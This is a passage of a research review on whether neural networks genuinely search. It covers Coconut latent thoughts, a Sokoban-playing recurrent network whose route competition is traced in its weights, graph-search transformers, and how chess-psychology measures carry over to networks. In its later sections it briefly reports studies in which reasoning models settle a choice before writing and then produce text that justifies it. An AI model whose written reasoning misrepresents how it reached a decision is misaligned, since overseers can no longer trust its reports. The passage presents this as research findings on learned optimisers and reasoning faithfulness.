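Coconut's latent thoughts leave many more continuations open than written steps do. But the number soon begins to fall, whereas in a breadth-first search it should keep growing with depth. Cui and colleagues conclude that Coconut prunes some paths before exploring them enough.

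Pruning is evidence against breadth-first search but not against search in general, because a search that compares continuations should drop a poor one when another looks better. A good comparison should also make the right answer more common among the surviving continuations, but here it became slightly less common. The number of continuations could also have fallen simply because most of the problem is done after five steps, leaving fewer ways to continue.

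The count of continuations also overstates how many alternatives a thought contains. A vector that represents no path clearly would also produce many different continuations, because it would make the model's next words more random. The variety is useful, since it raises the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right, but 100 varied guesses at an arithmetic problem will often include the right answer.

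### Where the three studies disagree

All three studies agree that fine-tuned Coconut can solve ProsQA almost as well without its thoughts, but they interpret this differently. Cui and colleagues treat it as a shortcut that bypasses the thoughts, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the model extracts the answer directly from the question. Aswal and colleagues reply that a model may have several ways to reach an answer, so it could use its thoughts when they are present and still solve the problem without them.

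To test this, they found the directions in which small changes to a thought most affect the model's error, and amplified the thought up to 100 times in those directions. This changed Coconut's answers on ProsQA much more often than amplifying it in random directions did. They conclude that the influence of thoughts is a matter of degree. That is fair, but a thought amplified 100 times is very different from any the model normally produces. In another test, they restored the original thoughts in a run that had received a different question, and this recovered none of the original answer on ProsQA. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts worked better than restoring the question. The simpler view that the thoughts do very little still seems right for ProsQA.

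The studies also differ on whether the breadth-first pattern exists. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found no step-by-step progress in fine-tuned Coconut, while Aswal and colleagues reproduced the pattern Hao's group reported. The difference probably comes from how they read the thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the output stage directly to the thoughts, which favoured the final answer. Aswal and colleagues made the model continue after the word "Every", which prompts it to state the next link in the chain. A model that already has the answer might still produce sensible links when prompted for them.

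The one chess study using Coconut also gives little support to the idea of search. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to choose chess moves using latent thoughts. Further training by trial and error raised the share of positions in which it played a legal move from 48% to 61%. Replacing its thoughts with one fixed vector for every board made no detectable difference. A fixed vector can't contain the candidate moves for a particular position, so the model could not have been comparing them in its thoughts. Replacing the thoughts with zeros, however, reduced legal moves to 9%. A researcher who had tried only zeros might have concluded that the model depended on the content of its thoughts, when it needed only something of roughly the usual form in their place.

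The networks trained from scratch are still the best place to look for a comparison in Coconut, because they rely on their thoughts and seem to keep several points in them. None of the three studies weakened one of those points and measured the others. Such a test would have to avoid the problem in Cruz's chess experiment, because Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also read the thoughts as probabilities that add up to one.

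## Networks whose planning algorithm has been worked out from the weights

In Leela and the language models, researchers mostly change some activations and infer from the output what the network was doing. In a few smaller networks, they have also read parts of the algorithm from the *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how one activation affects the next. This allows a more direct test of whether the network compares branches. If two branches affect each other, some weights must connect them, and an experimenter can remove those weights and see what changes.

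### Reading and redirecting plans in Sokoban

The best-understood of these networks is DRC(3,3), a recurrent network of the kind that Guez and colleagues trained to play Sokoban. Each level has four boxes, four targets and some walls in an 8 × 8 area, and the player must push every box onto a target. The network runs its three layers three times before each action, so it computes nine layers in sequence. Each layer has 32 *channels*, which are grids of activations with one number per square of the board. The network keeps these grids from one action to the next and updates them with *kernels*, small tables of weights that compute a square's new value from the old values at that square and its eight neighbours. Each kernel is the same for every square. Training rewarded the network for solving levels and deducted 0.1 points per step. The network had no built-in planning program or model of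 the game.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this type and used probes to look for its plans. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never". The probes received only the activations at that square, and they performed far better than probes trained on the picture of the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

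After each run through the layers, the arrows showed how far the routes had formed. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, and joined in the middle. Some changed before the player had moved. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the player off from another box. Within a few runs, the arrows changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the network first planned to send two boxes to the same target, then redirected one.

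To test whether the arrows affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 more in which a box could. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations along the short route, and added the direction for the desired move to those at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

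| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Using random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| Box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

The experiment shows that the network acts on the plans that the probes decode. It gives little evidence about how the network chooses between plans, because the researchers suppressed one route and promoted the other themselves.

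Bush and colleagues also argue that the network evaluates its plans, since it drops those that won't work. But a network could do this by trying one route at a time and moving to the next when it finds one blocked. A better test is to offer a shorter route while the current one still works, which the researchers did by removing a wall partway through a level. The network switched to the shorter route in three of their five published examples and kept the longer one in the other two. The researchers guess that it treats some routes as finished and stops looking.

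### How the network builds a route

In their 2025 paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that much of the plan can be read without probes. In a *path channel*, a high activation at a square means the player or a box will move in a particular direction from there. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of its route and a "right" channel on the next two. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others later steps, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

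The researchers inspected the 96 channels and sorted them into 59 path channels and 37 others. To test this sorting with an ablation, they erased what each group had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6% for the path channels and by 10.5% for the others. Because the path group is larger, they also erased a random 37 of its channels, which still reduced the share by 41.3%. Long plans therefore depend mainly on the path channels, though the others matter too.

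The kernels between these channels show how a route forms:

1. Kernels that detect boxes and targets activate the path channels on nearby squares.
2. Forward kernels extend a route from a box. If "right" is active on one square, they activate it on the next square to the right. Backward kernels do the reverse from a target.
3. Other kernels pass activation from one direction to another, which lets a route turn. Their weights are smaller, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it.
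4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the route from growing.
5. The extension kernels also carry these negative values back along the route, which erases the squares leading to a dead end.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the last step in a level where a route growing backward from a target could go straight up or turn. It went up, turned at a wall and hit a second wall. Negative values then spread back to the junction and weakened the upward route, after which the other route became active and reached the box. When they forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it. They repeated this kind of change in cases from 512 other levels where a planned square had suddenly faded next to a negative value. This change prevented the fading 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones.

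This account also explains why extra time did not help the network solve large zig-zag levels. Activations fade as a route gets longer, and training on small boards had made the kernels strong enough only for short routes. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 raised the largest level the network could solve from 15 × 15 squares to 25 × 25.

Pruning makes the result of one branch affect another, because the second route becomes active when the first fails. But nothing has yet compared two routes that both work.

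### Two routes that are equally good

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level for that case. In this simplified version, B is the box, T is the target and the arrows show the two routes.

```
B > > v
v . . v
v . . v
> > > T
```

Both routes appear in the path channels almost immediately, and "down" and "right" have similar activations on the box's square. Over the next two steps, the slightly weaker direction disappears, because negative weights between the short-term channels for different directions make each direction suppress the others on the same square. Setting the weights between "down" and "right" to zero kept both routes active.

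A simplified calculation shows why. Let d and r be the activations of "down" and "right" on the box's square. Suppose that in each round a direction keeps a fraction s of its own activation and loses c times the other's:

new d = s × d − c × r

new r = s × r − c × d

Each round then multiplies the relative lead, (d − r)/(d + r), by (s + c)/(s − c). The trained network's weights average about 0.5 within a direction and −0.2 between directions, which would make this factor 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A split of 52 to 48 is a lead of 0.04, which grows to 0.09, 0.22 and 0.51, then passes 1 in the fourth round, when "right" falls below zero. If c is zero, the lead stays at 0.04 and both routes survive. The real network has many more channels and doesn't simply add and subtract, so the number of rounds is only illustrative.

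The chess and rhyming experiments lacked this evidence. Unlike move probabilities, the activations in path channels don't have to add up to one, so a route can lose activation only if something in the network suppresses it. The researchers identified the weights responsible for this suppression and removed them. The demonstration uses a single hand-built level, but they found similar weights in most of the four other networks they trained from different random starting points.

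### What decides the winner

The network usually picks the shorter of two routes because the shorter one normally connects the box to the target first and then suppresses the other. This can happen without the network comparing their lengths.

To separate these explanations, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two partial routes, 13 and 7 squares long, into the network's activations at the start of a level. When each route had two squares left to complete, both reached the target, and the network chose the longer one because it arrived with a higher activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. The network therefore chooses the route that connects first, or the one with the higher activation if both connect at the same time. The longer route scores at least 0.6 points lower under the training reward, but the path channels do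 not represent this difference.

The process could still count as search despite this, because ordinary breadth-first search doesn't compare lengths either. It finds the shortest route by reaching the target along that route first, and it would also make mistakes if a longer route got a head start. Unlike in breadth-first search, the strength of a route in the network depends partly on its shape, because straight stretches carry activation better than turns. This bias is sensible in Sokoban, where the player has to walk around a box to push it in a new direction, but it is not an evaluation of the whole route.

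DRC(3,3) partly meets the strict definition. It works out at least two branches, and competition between them settles the choice before the output, but it only partly evaluates where each branch leads. A route's activation reflects whether the route reaches a target and avoids obstacles, but not how long it is. The network therefore searches for a route that works, and that route is likely to be short because of the way routes grow. The competition may also explain the missed shortcuts in Bush's levels, because a completed route would suppress a new one before it could connect.

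The competing plans are routes for a single box. Much of Sokoban's difficulty is in deciding which box to move first, and Taufeeque and colleagues say they cannot yet explain how the network switches between boxes. They also found that moving the player by one square can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Nobody has shown that the network compares complete solutions to a level.

### The claim that this is a learned optimiser

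Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as proof that learned optimisers, in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, exist. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 post about their earlier work, had already called the network a learned optimiser, mainly because it solves more levels when given extra computing time. The later work makes a much better case because it identifies the parts: the path channels hold candidate plans, the extension kernels encode where each push leads, and the negative weights select a plan. The selection ignores the cost of each step, which the training reward includes. This is a harmless example of the mismatch that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

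One objection comes from the researchers' own definition of search. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for their conference talk, describes search as considering many plans and picking the best one by some criterion. The 13-square route was not the best by the training reward, so the criterion has to be something like "the strongest connection to a target". But if any rule that settles a competition counts as a criterion, it is hard to say what would not count as search.

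The other objection is that Hubinger and colleagues require an explicitly represented objective. DRC(3,3) has channels that mark the targets, but the aim of getting boxes onto them is built into the kernels that start and extend routes. Taufeeque and colleagues reply, in effect, that the path channels' activations act as a value function, an estimate of how good each action is. They concede that these activations don't behave like ordinary estimates of future reward.

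Whether a network counts as a learned optimiser depends largely on the definition. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about work from 2023 that led to the Sokoban research, describes a simpler network that fills in a maze's dead ends until only the path between two points is left. The post calls this "technically a learned optimizer", but adds that it can pursue only a very limited range of goals. The network never has to choose between two working routes, because its mazes have only one. DRC(3,3) is a stronger example because it does choose between routes. It is reasonable to call DRC(3,3) a learned optimiser if the objective can be as narrow as connecting boxes to targets, but it is weak evidence that networks learn objectives they could pursue in many different ways.

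### Transformers that find paths through graphs

Sokoban boards suit a network that copies activations from square to square. Transformers have to learn from a list which points are connected, and researchers have worked out how some small transformers do this.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on trees with 16 nodes. The input lists the connections in random order, then the goal and the root, and the network must write the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

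The network works backward from the goal. Its first layer copies the upper node of each edge to the position of the lower node, and copies the goal to the last position in the input. Each later layer looks up the edge leading into the node it has reached and adds the node above to the path. With six layers, the network can climb five edges.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether an attention head only supplies the point at a particular height above the goal. They replaced the head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same point at that height. If the head supplies nothing else, the swap should not hurt performance. Performance stayed close to normal on paths of up to five connections.

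For longer paths, the network also climbs from other points and stores these partial paths at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. If the last position holds B–C–G and a comma holds A–E–B, the network can join them at B to get A–E–B–C–G. Replacing the stored partial paths barely hurt performance on short paths but hurt it considerably on longer ones.

Tracing back from the goal in a tree is single-line look-ahead in reverse, because every point has only one point above it and there is never a choice to make. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports the same backward method in transformers trained on star-shaped graphs like those of Xu and colleagues, which also have only one path back from the goal.

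Brinkmann's network compares alternatives in one limited way. When the goal is too far away, it scores next points that have further points below them higher than dead ends. It does this scoring in parallel and only one step deep, with each connection adding to or subtracting from the scores of the points it joins.

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used graphs in which several paths can lead to the goal. Their networks had to name the next point on any path to the goal. The position for each point stores a set of points that can be reached from it, and each layer merges some of these sets. If the set for point 1 contains 3, and the set for point 3 contains 5, the next layer can add 5 to the set for point 1. Because the sets can double in size at every layer, six layers could in principle cover paths of up to 2⁶, or 64, steps.

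Saparov and colleagues found the merging algorithm by changing attention weights one at a time, noting which ones mattered, and using patching to identify the information each one depended on. They tested 2,000 inputs and found the algorithm for almost all of them in networks that had learned the task, but not in an untrained network. The merging was less efficient than it could have been. A network trained on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead could also solve problems that required 13 or 14, but no more. Training succeeded less often as the graphs grew, and making these small networks bigger did not help.

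### Whether spreading in parallel counts as comparing

All these networks follow connections in parallel, but they do different things when two branches meet.

| Network | What spreads | What happens where branches meet |
|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | The points above the goal | Tracing back from the goal, they never meet |
| Saparov and colleagues | Sets of reachable points | The network combines the sets |
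| Taufeeque and colleagues | Activation along planned pushes | The stronger direction suppresses the weaker |

Combining sets discards the information needed to compare routes. Suppose two routes lead from A to D, one of length 3 and the other of length 5. The merged set records that A reaches D, but not by which route or at what length. The network's choice of next step depends only on which neighbours can reach the goal. Each neighbour gets a yes or no independently of the others, so this is parallel scoring. In Saparov's task, all neighbours that could reach the goal were equally correct choices.

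A small change to the update turns it into a comparison. The *Bellman–Ford algorithm*, a standard method for finding shortest paths, stores a distance for each point and repeatedly applies the rule

distance to v = min(current distance to v, distance to u + cost of the link from u to v).

*MINAR* (2026) reports finding a circuit that compares routes by length in a graph neural network, a type of network that passes information along the connections of a graph. If routes of length 3 and 5 both lead to node D, the circuit keeps 3 and discards 5. The network was trained to predict shortest distances, and that task all but requires comparing alternatives, because the network can't give the shortest distance without ruling out longer routes.

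The same distinction applies to the theory behind Coconut. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can determine which points are reachable by keeping many paths in one latent thought and extending them together. It also reports that trained networks develop these mixtures of paths without being explicitly taught to. A network can therefore explore many paths at once, but testing reachability again requires only a yes-or-no answer.

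Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, argue that trees largely remove the need for genuine search, and prove results for graphs with loops and dead ends. They show that if a transformer can write down each step, two layers are enough for *depth-first search*, which follows one branch until it fails and then backs up. A transformer with k layers (k ≥ 3) can also check which points lie within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, or 9 steps for six layers. These proofs show what transformers can compute and, for the two-layer case, what training can produce. Depth-first search is search in the everyday sense, but it drops a branch when it reaches a dead end, without judging whether another branch is better.

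The difference between reaching a goal and comparing outcomes matters more in chess, because the opponent chooses every second move. By merging sets of reachable positions, a network could determine whether checkmate is possible if both players cooperate, as in a helpmate. To find a forced mate, it must check that every reply still loses, and to choose between ordinary moves, it must estimate which reply is worst for its own side. An exact method would therefore have to compare outcomes at each of the opponent's turns, though a network could learn patterns that usually predict the best reply without that comparison.

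## Which of the chess-psychology measures can be used on networks

Psychologists designed their measures for players whose thinking they could not observe. A researcher can record every activation in a network and change any of them, so some of the measures can be more exact for networks than for people. Other measures assume that a player considers one line at a time, which most networks don't do.

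The table shows whether each measure can be used on networks. A *feed-forward* network, such as Leela, runs through its layers once, while a recurrent network repeats them. A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Human measure | Nearest equivalent in a network | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct candidate moves | First moves whose score changes when their own continuation is disturbed | Carries over with changes |
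| Greatest depth | The furthest future move whose disturbance changes a score | Carries over with changes |
| Order of candidates | The layer or step at which each continuation starts to matter | Carries over with changes |
| Returns to a candidate | Repeated revision of a branch | Fails in feed-forward networks, carries over with changes in recurrent ones |
| Moves per minute | None within a single pass | Fails |
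| Gaze | Attention weights | Fails without ablation |
| Time limits | Fewer layers, fewer recurrent steps or less written reasoning | Poor for layers, good for the other two |
| Familiar-solution experiment | The same kind of paired positions | Carries over |
| Fitted search models | The same models, fitted to the network's probabilities | Weak evidence about mechanism |
| Think-aloud protocol | A reasoning model's text | Carries over with changes |

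### Counting candidates by disturbing their continuations

The easiest way to count a network's candidate moves is to measure how widely it spreads its probability. The *effective number* of moves is

e^(−Σ p ln p),

which is 4 if four moves are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 give 3.2. But this number describes only the output, and a network that matches patterns could produce the same probabilities without working out any continuation. The number can also be too low. A network might work out three lines, find that two of them lose, and output 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, which gives an effective number of 1.1.

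A chess player's candidate is a move the player has examined. The closest equivalent in a network is a first move whose score depends on its own continuation. To test a move m, a researcher disturbs the activations that should carry its continuation, such as those on the landing square of the third move, and measures the change in

score(m) = ln p(m) − average of ln p over several unrelated moves.

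Subtracting the average removes the automatic gains and losses that occur because probabilities add up to one. The *causal candidate count* is the number of first moves whose score changes clearly more than it does after disturbances of the same size elsewhere. Here is an invented example with the same four probabilities:

| First move | Probability | Change in score when its continuation is disturbed | Typical change from other disturbances | Counted? |
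|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1.6 | ±0.2 | Yes |
| B | 0.3 | −0.1 | ±0.2 | No |
| C | 0.1 | +0.1 | ±0.2 | No |
| D | 0.1 | 0.0 | ±0.2 | No |

The effective number is 3.2, but the causal candidate count is 1.

The count should include both increases and decreases in a move's score. If a network has rejected a move because it found a refutation, disturbing its computation of that refutation should raise the move's score. In the running example with the black bishop on d2, disturbing what the network has computed about the block on h6 should raise the score of the knight sacrifice. Rejected candidates are the most likely to be missed if we look only at output probabilities.

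The count can be too low because the researcher has to guess the continuation. Playing the move on the board and running the network again gives a likely continuation, but the network may have represented a different reply in its original pass. The count can also be too low if the network stores the same information in several places, because damaging one of them then has no effect.

The count of candidate moves can be too high because a multi-move pattern that uses the same squares would also pass the test. Testing every legal move also produces false positives. If the test wrongly counts 5% of 30 legal moves, it adds 1.5 false candidates on average.

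The researcher has to count separately in each position, because averages like Cruz's can combine positions in which the network follows different single lines. Even a correct count measures only breadth, so scoring three lines in parallel and searching over the same three would both give a count of 3.

### Order, returns and speed

In a feed-forward network, every layer processes all the squares at once, so there is no sequence of candidate moves that could show a return to move A after considering move B. To examine a branch a second time, the network would need separate trained weights in a later layer.

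The speed of considering candidate moves is also not a useful measure for networks. The players in Gobet's study took up a new one about every two and a half minutes, and a faster player could examine more moves in the same time. Leela does the same arithmetic on every board, so dividing its candidate count by its 15 layers would add no information beyond the count itself.

A researcher can partly measure the order in which a network examines branches by finding the earliest layer at which disturbing each continuation changes the score of its first move. If the network works out branch A before branch B, B's continuation should start to matter at a later layer, whereas if it works them out in parallel, both should start to matter at about the same layer. The continuations must be equally long, because a longer one may need more layers either way.

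The same measurement gives a rough equivalent of the orientation phase, in which players assess the position before they examine any moves. This phase averaged 1.1 minutes for Gobet's masters and 4.2 minutes for the weakest group. In a network, the equivalent would be the number of layers before any continuation matters.

Returns make more sense as a measure in a recurrent network. In the Sokoban network, the path channels show how strong each route is after every run through the layers. In a return, one route would weaken while another strengthened, and then the first would recover. But activations can rise and fall for unrelated reasons, so a researcher would have to check that the first route recovered because the second had failed. If so, forcing the second route to succeed should prevent the recovery.

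That intervention directly tests whether the result of one branch affects another. De Groot's count of returns was indirect evidence of this, the best anyone could get from a person. In a network, returns are mainly useful for choosing which positions to intervene on.

### Attention is a poor substitute for gaze

An attention map is harder to interpret than a record of eye movements, although both show which squares receive the most attention. Leela has 360 attention heads rather than a single gaze, and a large attention weight doesn't show what information a head moves or whether later layers use it.

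*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews the dispute over whether attention explains a network's output. Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing heavily attended words often had little effect, while removing lightly attended ones sometimes caused catastrophic failures.

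*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports the same mismatch between attention and influence in a network that takes a numbered list of values as input and is trained on a number theory problem. The network attended most to positions 11 and 13, but patching had the largest effect at position 31, which received less than 1% of the attention in the head examined. Position 11 wasn't among the ten most influential positions.

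*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) reports a similar result for weights that control how much a layer draws on each earlier layer. In one part of the network, the most heavily weighted source had a weight of 0.603, and removing it lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.25. Removing the original input, which had less than half that weight, lowered it by 6.38.

Some studies find attention maps that resemble human gaze, but they first have to choose which head to compare. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) had transformers describe 200 images and reported, for each transformer, the one head out of 32 that best matched people's fixations. Cross-validation showed that the choice of head was stable, but the match is not evidence about the other 31 heads or about whether the chosen head drives the output. Finding one head among Leela's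 360 that resembles a grandmaster's gaze would be even less informative.

Attention weights sometimes match causal importance, and in Leela's head L12H12 they often do, but researchers learned this only by ablating the head's connections. So attention weights are best used to choose what to ablate.

### Giving a network less time

The obvious equivalent of time pressure for a feed-forward network is to read its move from an earlier layer, as the logit lens does. Using this method, Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's success rate on harder puzzles rises up to 24.8 times as fast in the last layers as in the middle ones.

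A blitz player knows that time is short and chooses a move in time. Leela is trained to produce a good move only at its final layer, so worse play when it is cut off at layer 8 does not show that it needs the last layers to finish a search.

Recurrent networks are better suited to this test because they can run for different numbers of steps without losing layers. Success rates alone still don't separate depth from breadth, as the Sokoban results showed. Applying the causal candidate count after each step would be more useful. A network that examines moves one after another should gain candidates over time, while one that works in parallel should keep the same candidates and extend their continuations.

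With reasoning models, researchers can cut off the text and ask for an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) also trained a probe to predict the final answer from the activations so far. They stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was confident enough and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This kept 97% of the model's performance while saving 68% of the text on general-knowledge questions and 50% on graduate-level science questions. Much of the text was therefore unnecessary, especially on the easier questions, and any comparisons in it would have come too late to matter.

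### A familiar move and a better one

The familiar-solution experiment needs only positions and answers, so it can be used on networks almost unchanged. The original position with two mates is unsuitable for Leela, because Leela's training doesn't reward a faster mate. A better position would have a familiar move that keeps a small advantage and a less familiar one that wins. A second version of the position would be changed slightly so that the familiar move no longer works but the less familiar one still wins.

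Medicine offers a model for scoring the results. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, wrote 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions. In each pair, the control case is typical of one disease, and the trap case changes only the key evidence, so that a different diagnosis becomes correct. Their measure of fixation is

trap rate = pairs with the control right and its diagnosis repeated in the trap / pairs with the control right.

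Leaving out pairs in which the model fails the control case avoids counting a lack of knowledge as fixation. In the chess version, the control would be the same position changed so that the familiar move no longer works. The trap rate would then be the share of positions in which the network finds the better move in the control but plays the familiar one when both moves work.

Researchers have found this kind of fixation in reasoning models outside medicine too. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), for example, describes a card-guessing puzzle simplified until the answer was easy. The models added back complications from more familiar versions, such as a second card.

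A high trap rate has at least two explanations. The network may never have worked out the better move, or it may have worked it out and then rejected it. In *MedEinst*, GPT-5 completely ignored the key symptoms in more than 35% of its errors, which resembles the first case. Leela's forgotten puzzles look more like the second, since the right move ranks first at an intermediate layer and disturbing its continuation still has an effect. Yet 45.6% of those puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of these mates take the player only two moves.

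Bilalić and colleagues used players' gaze to find out whether they were considering the better solution. For a network, the causal candidate count would show this more directly, by testing whether the network's score for the better move depends on what comes after that move.

### Fitting search models to a network's choices

A tree-search model is easier to fit to a network's moves than to a person's. Leela gives a probability for every legal move, so researchers don't need to estimate its preferences from single choices, and they can run it on thousands of positions. But Leela learned to predict the choices of a tree search, so a tree-search model should fit its moves well even if Leela relies entirely on pattern recognition.

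Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their four-in-a-row study by taking the trees from the models' written reasoning. They then fitted only the rule that turns a tree into a choice. One version calculates the value of a position s as

V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (best value among the positions that follow),

where h(s) is a quick judgement of s from patterns on the board, and "best" means best for the player whose turn it is. If γ is 0, the rule looks only at the position after the first move. If γ is 1, it judges only the ends of the lines and passes those judgements back.

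The fitted γ was close to 0 for every language model. For people playing the same game, van Opheusden and colleagues found that a tree-search model predicted choices better than a model without look-ahead. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people's search trees came from the fitted model rather than from anything they said.

Even a γ of 1 would not have been evidence of search in the strict sense. Chen and colleagues' rule calculates the value of each first move separately and then sets

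P(move) = e^V(move) / Σ e^V.

The rule combines the branches only in this last formula, so it describes parallel scoring. To detect search by fitting models, researchers would need to compare the rule with a model in which a result on one branch changes how much work goes into another.

### Coding a model's written reasoning

The written reasoning of reasoning models is the closest equivalent to a think-aloud protocol, and researchers can collect far more of it than psychologists could from people. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) used Go problems in which the player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. They had a language model turn each written solution into a tree of candidate first moves, replies and verdicts, which also records jumps between candidates. They count a jump to a candidate already visited as backtracking, which de Groot called non-immediate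 re-investigation.

The method loses immediate re-investigations because it merges repeated mentions of the same move at the same point in the tree. On 300 sampled problems, the automatic coding agreed with human experts 93–98% of the time.

Bai and colleagues combine some of their counts into a score for search efficiency. Half of the score depends on spending little effort on wrong candidates, and half on reaching the right candidate early. A model that examined only the right move would do very well, so the score measures how well a model directs its effort, not whether it compares moves. The effect of supplying candidates is more useful for studying comparison. Kimi-K2.5 solved 52.0% of the easy problems when it was given four first moves to choose from, and 27.8% when it had to find the candidates itself. Part of that drop occurs because guessing among four moves is easier, but the two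 versions could still help separate finding candidates from evaluating them, which de Groot's transcripts mix together.

Other researchers use "backtracking" for different things. The coding rules in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) require the text to revise or abandon an idea explicitly, and classify the comparison of two valid paths as branching. The rules in *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) count both returns to an earlier idea and any change of direction. Applied to chess, the three definitions would disagree on simple cases:

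| What the text does | De Groot's returns | Backtracks in *CEDAR-GRPO* | Backtracks in *Characterizing Deep Research* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects A, examines B, plays B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Examines A, then B, then A again, finding fault with neither | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second case is better evidence of comparing alternatives, but one of the definitions excludes it. Published backtracking rates therefore can't be used in place of de Groot's counts unless someone recodes the text.

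Omissions are also harder to detect in a model's text than in a person's speech. Przewoźnik and Biela point out that a player who works out a whole line silently usually pauses noticeably. A language model can evaluate one move while writing about another, without pausing.

Many commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning. Chen and colleagues excluded these models, while Bai and colleagues analysed the summaries but warned against comparing their length with that of full reasoning. A summary could easily omit a brief return to an earlier move, so counting returns requires the full text.

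### Whether the text reflects the computation

A model may have made its choice before it writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search engine. The probes often succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations towards the opposite decision changed what the model did in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning then often justified the new choice.

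De Groot's counts would badly mislead anyone who applied them to an example from Boppana and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options of a multiple-choice question about the term "New World Order" three times, but the answer was apparently already settled, since a probe showed more than 90% confidence in the same option from the start. If the model took the options in the same order each time, that would count as 12 fresh starts on four candidates, with eight non-immediate returns. Few of de Groot's players returned to moves that often.

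However, a high rate of returns may indicate real uncertainty, even if it doesn't show when the model changed its mind. Turning points (reconsiderations, backtracking or sudden realisations) occurred in 2.0% of DeepSeek-R1's steps in answers where the probe was confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in other answers. On harder questions, the probe's accuracy also rose as the reasoning went on. But turning points did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations tended to follow such shifts on the easier questions, while in another model, GPT-OSS, turning points tended to come before the shifts.

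In some tasks, a probe can reliably read the decision only at the end of the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how well a probe could separate two possible decisions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning, which was no better than a method that used only the text. It scored 0.976 at the end.

These probe results need a further check, because a model's activations must contain a candidate's name just before the model writes it, whether or not the model favours that candidate. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the next candidate a model would mention and for its final answer. They tested both just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate. The next-candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time (guessing would give about 23%),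 and the final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time (guessing would give about 19%).

A researcher who read off the "favoured" candidate at each point could therefore find the sequence A, B, A just because the model was about to write those names. But in another model, which was answering general-knowledge questions, Han and colleagues could read the final answer more easily than the next mention. The model, task and type of probe all differed, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Training both probes at the same points in the text would show which case applies.

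Changing the text gives stronger evidence than reading the activations. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) slightly altered the numbers in one written step and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. It did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too, then averaged the sizes of the two changes. For about 35% of the steps that the model Kimi-K2.6 wrote on a set of mathematics problems, this average was at most 0.005. Some of these steps were checks of earlier work, which closely resemble re-investigations.

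Chen and colleagues showed that the reasoning text influences the choice of move in their four-in-a-row games. They deleted parts of the text and had three models choose again. Deleting only the closing statement of the decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. Also deleting everything about the chosen move changed it in 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of turns for the three models. Restoring only what the text said about that move and its immediate consequences reduced these figures to between 2.5% and 4.5%.

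Removing the longest discussion of a rejected move changed the choice in at most 1.2% of turns. This would happen if the models ignored the alternatives, but also if they compared them properly, because a move A that is better than B remains the best move after B is removed from the text. To test whether the comparison affects the choice, a researcher would have to keep B and rewrite its continuation so that B wins. The same kind of rewriting would show which returns to a move should be counted, since a return to A is only part of the text if nothing the model might find there could change its choice.

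## An experiment that could decide between the explanations

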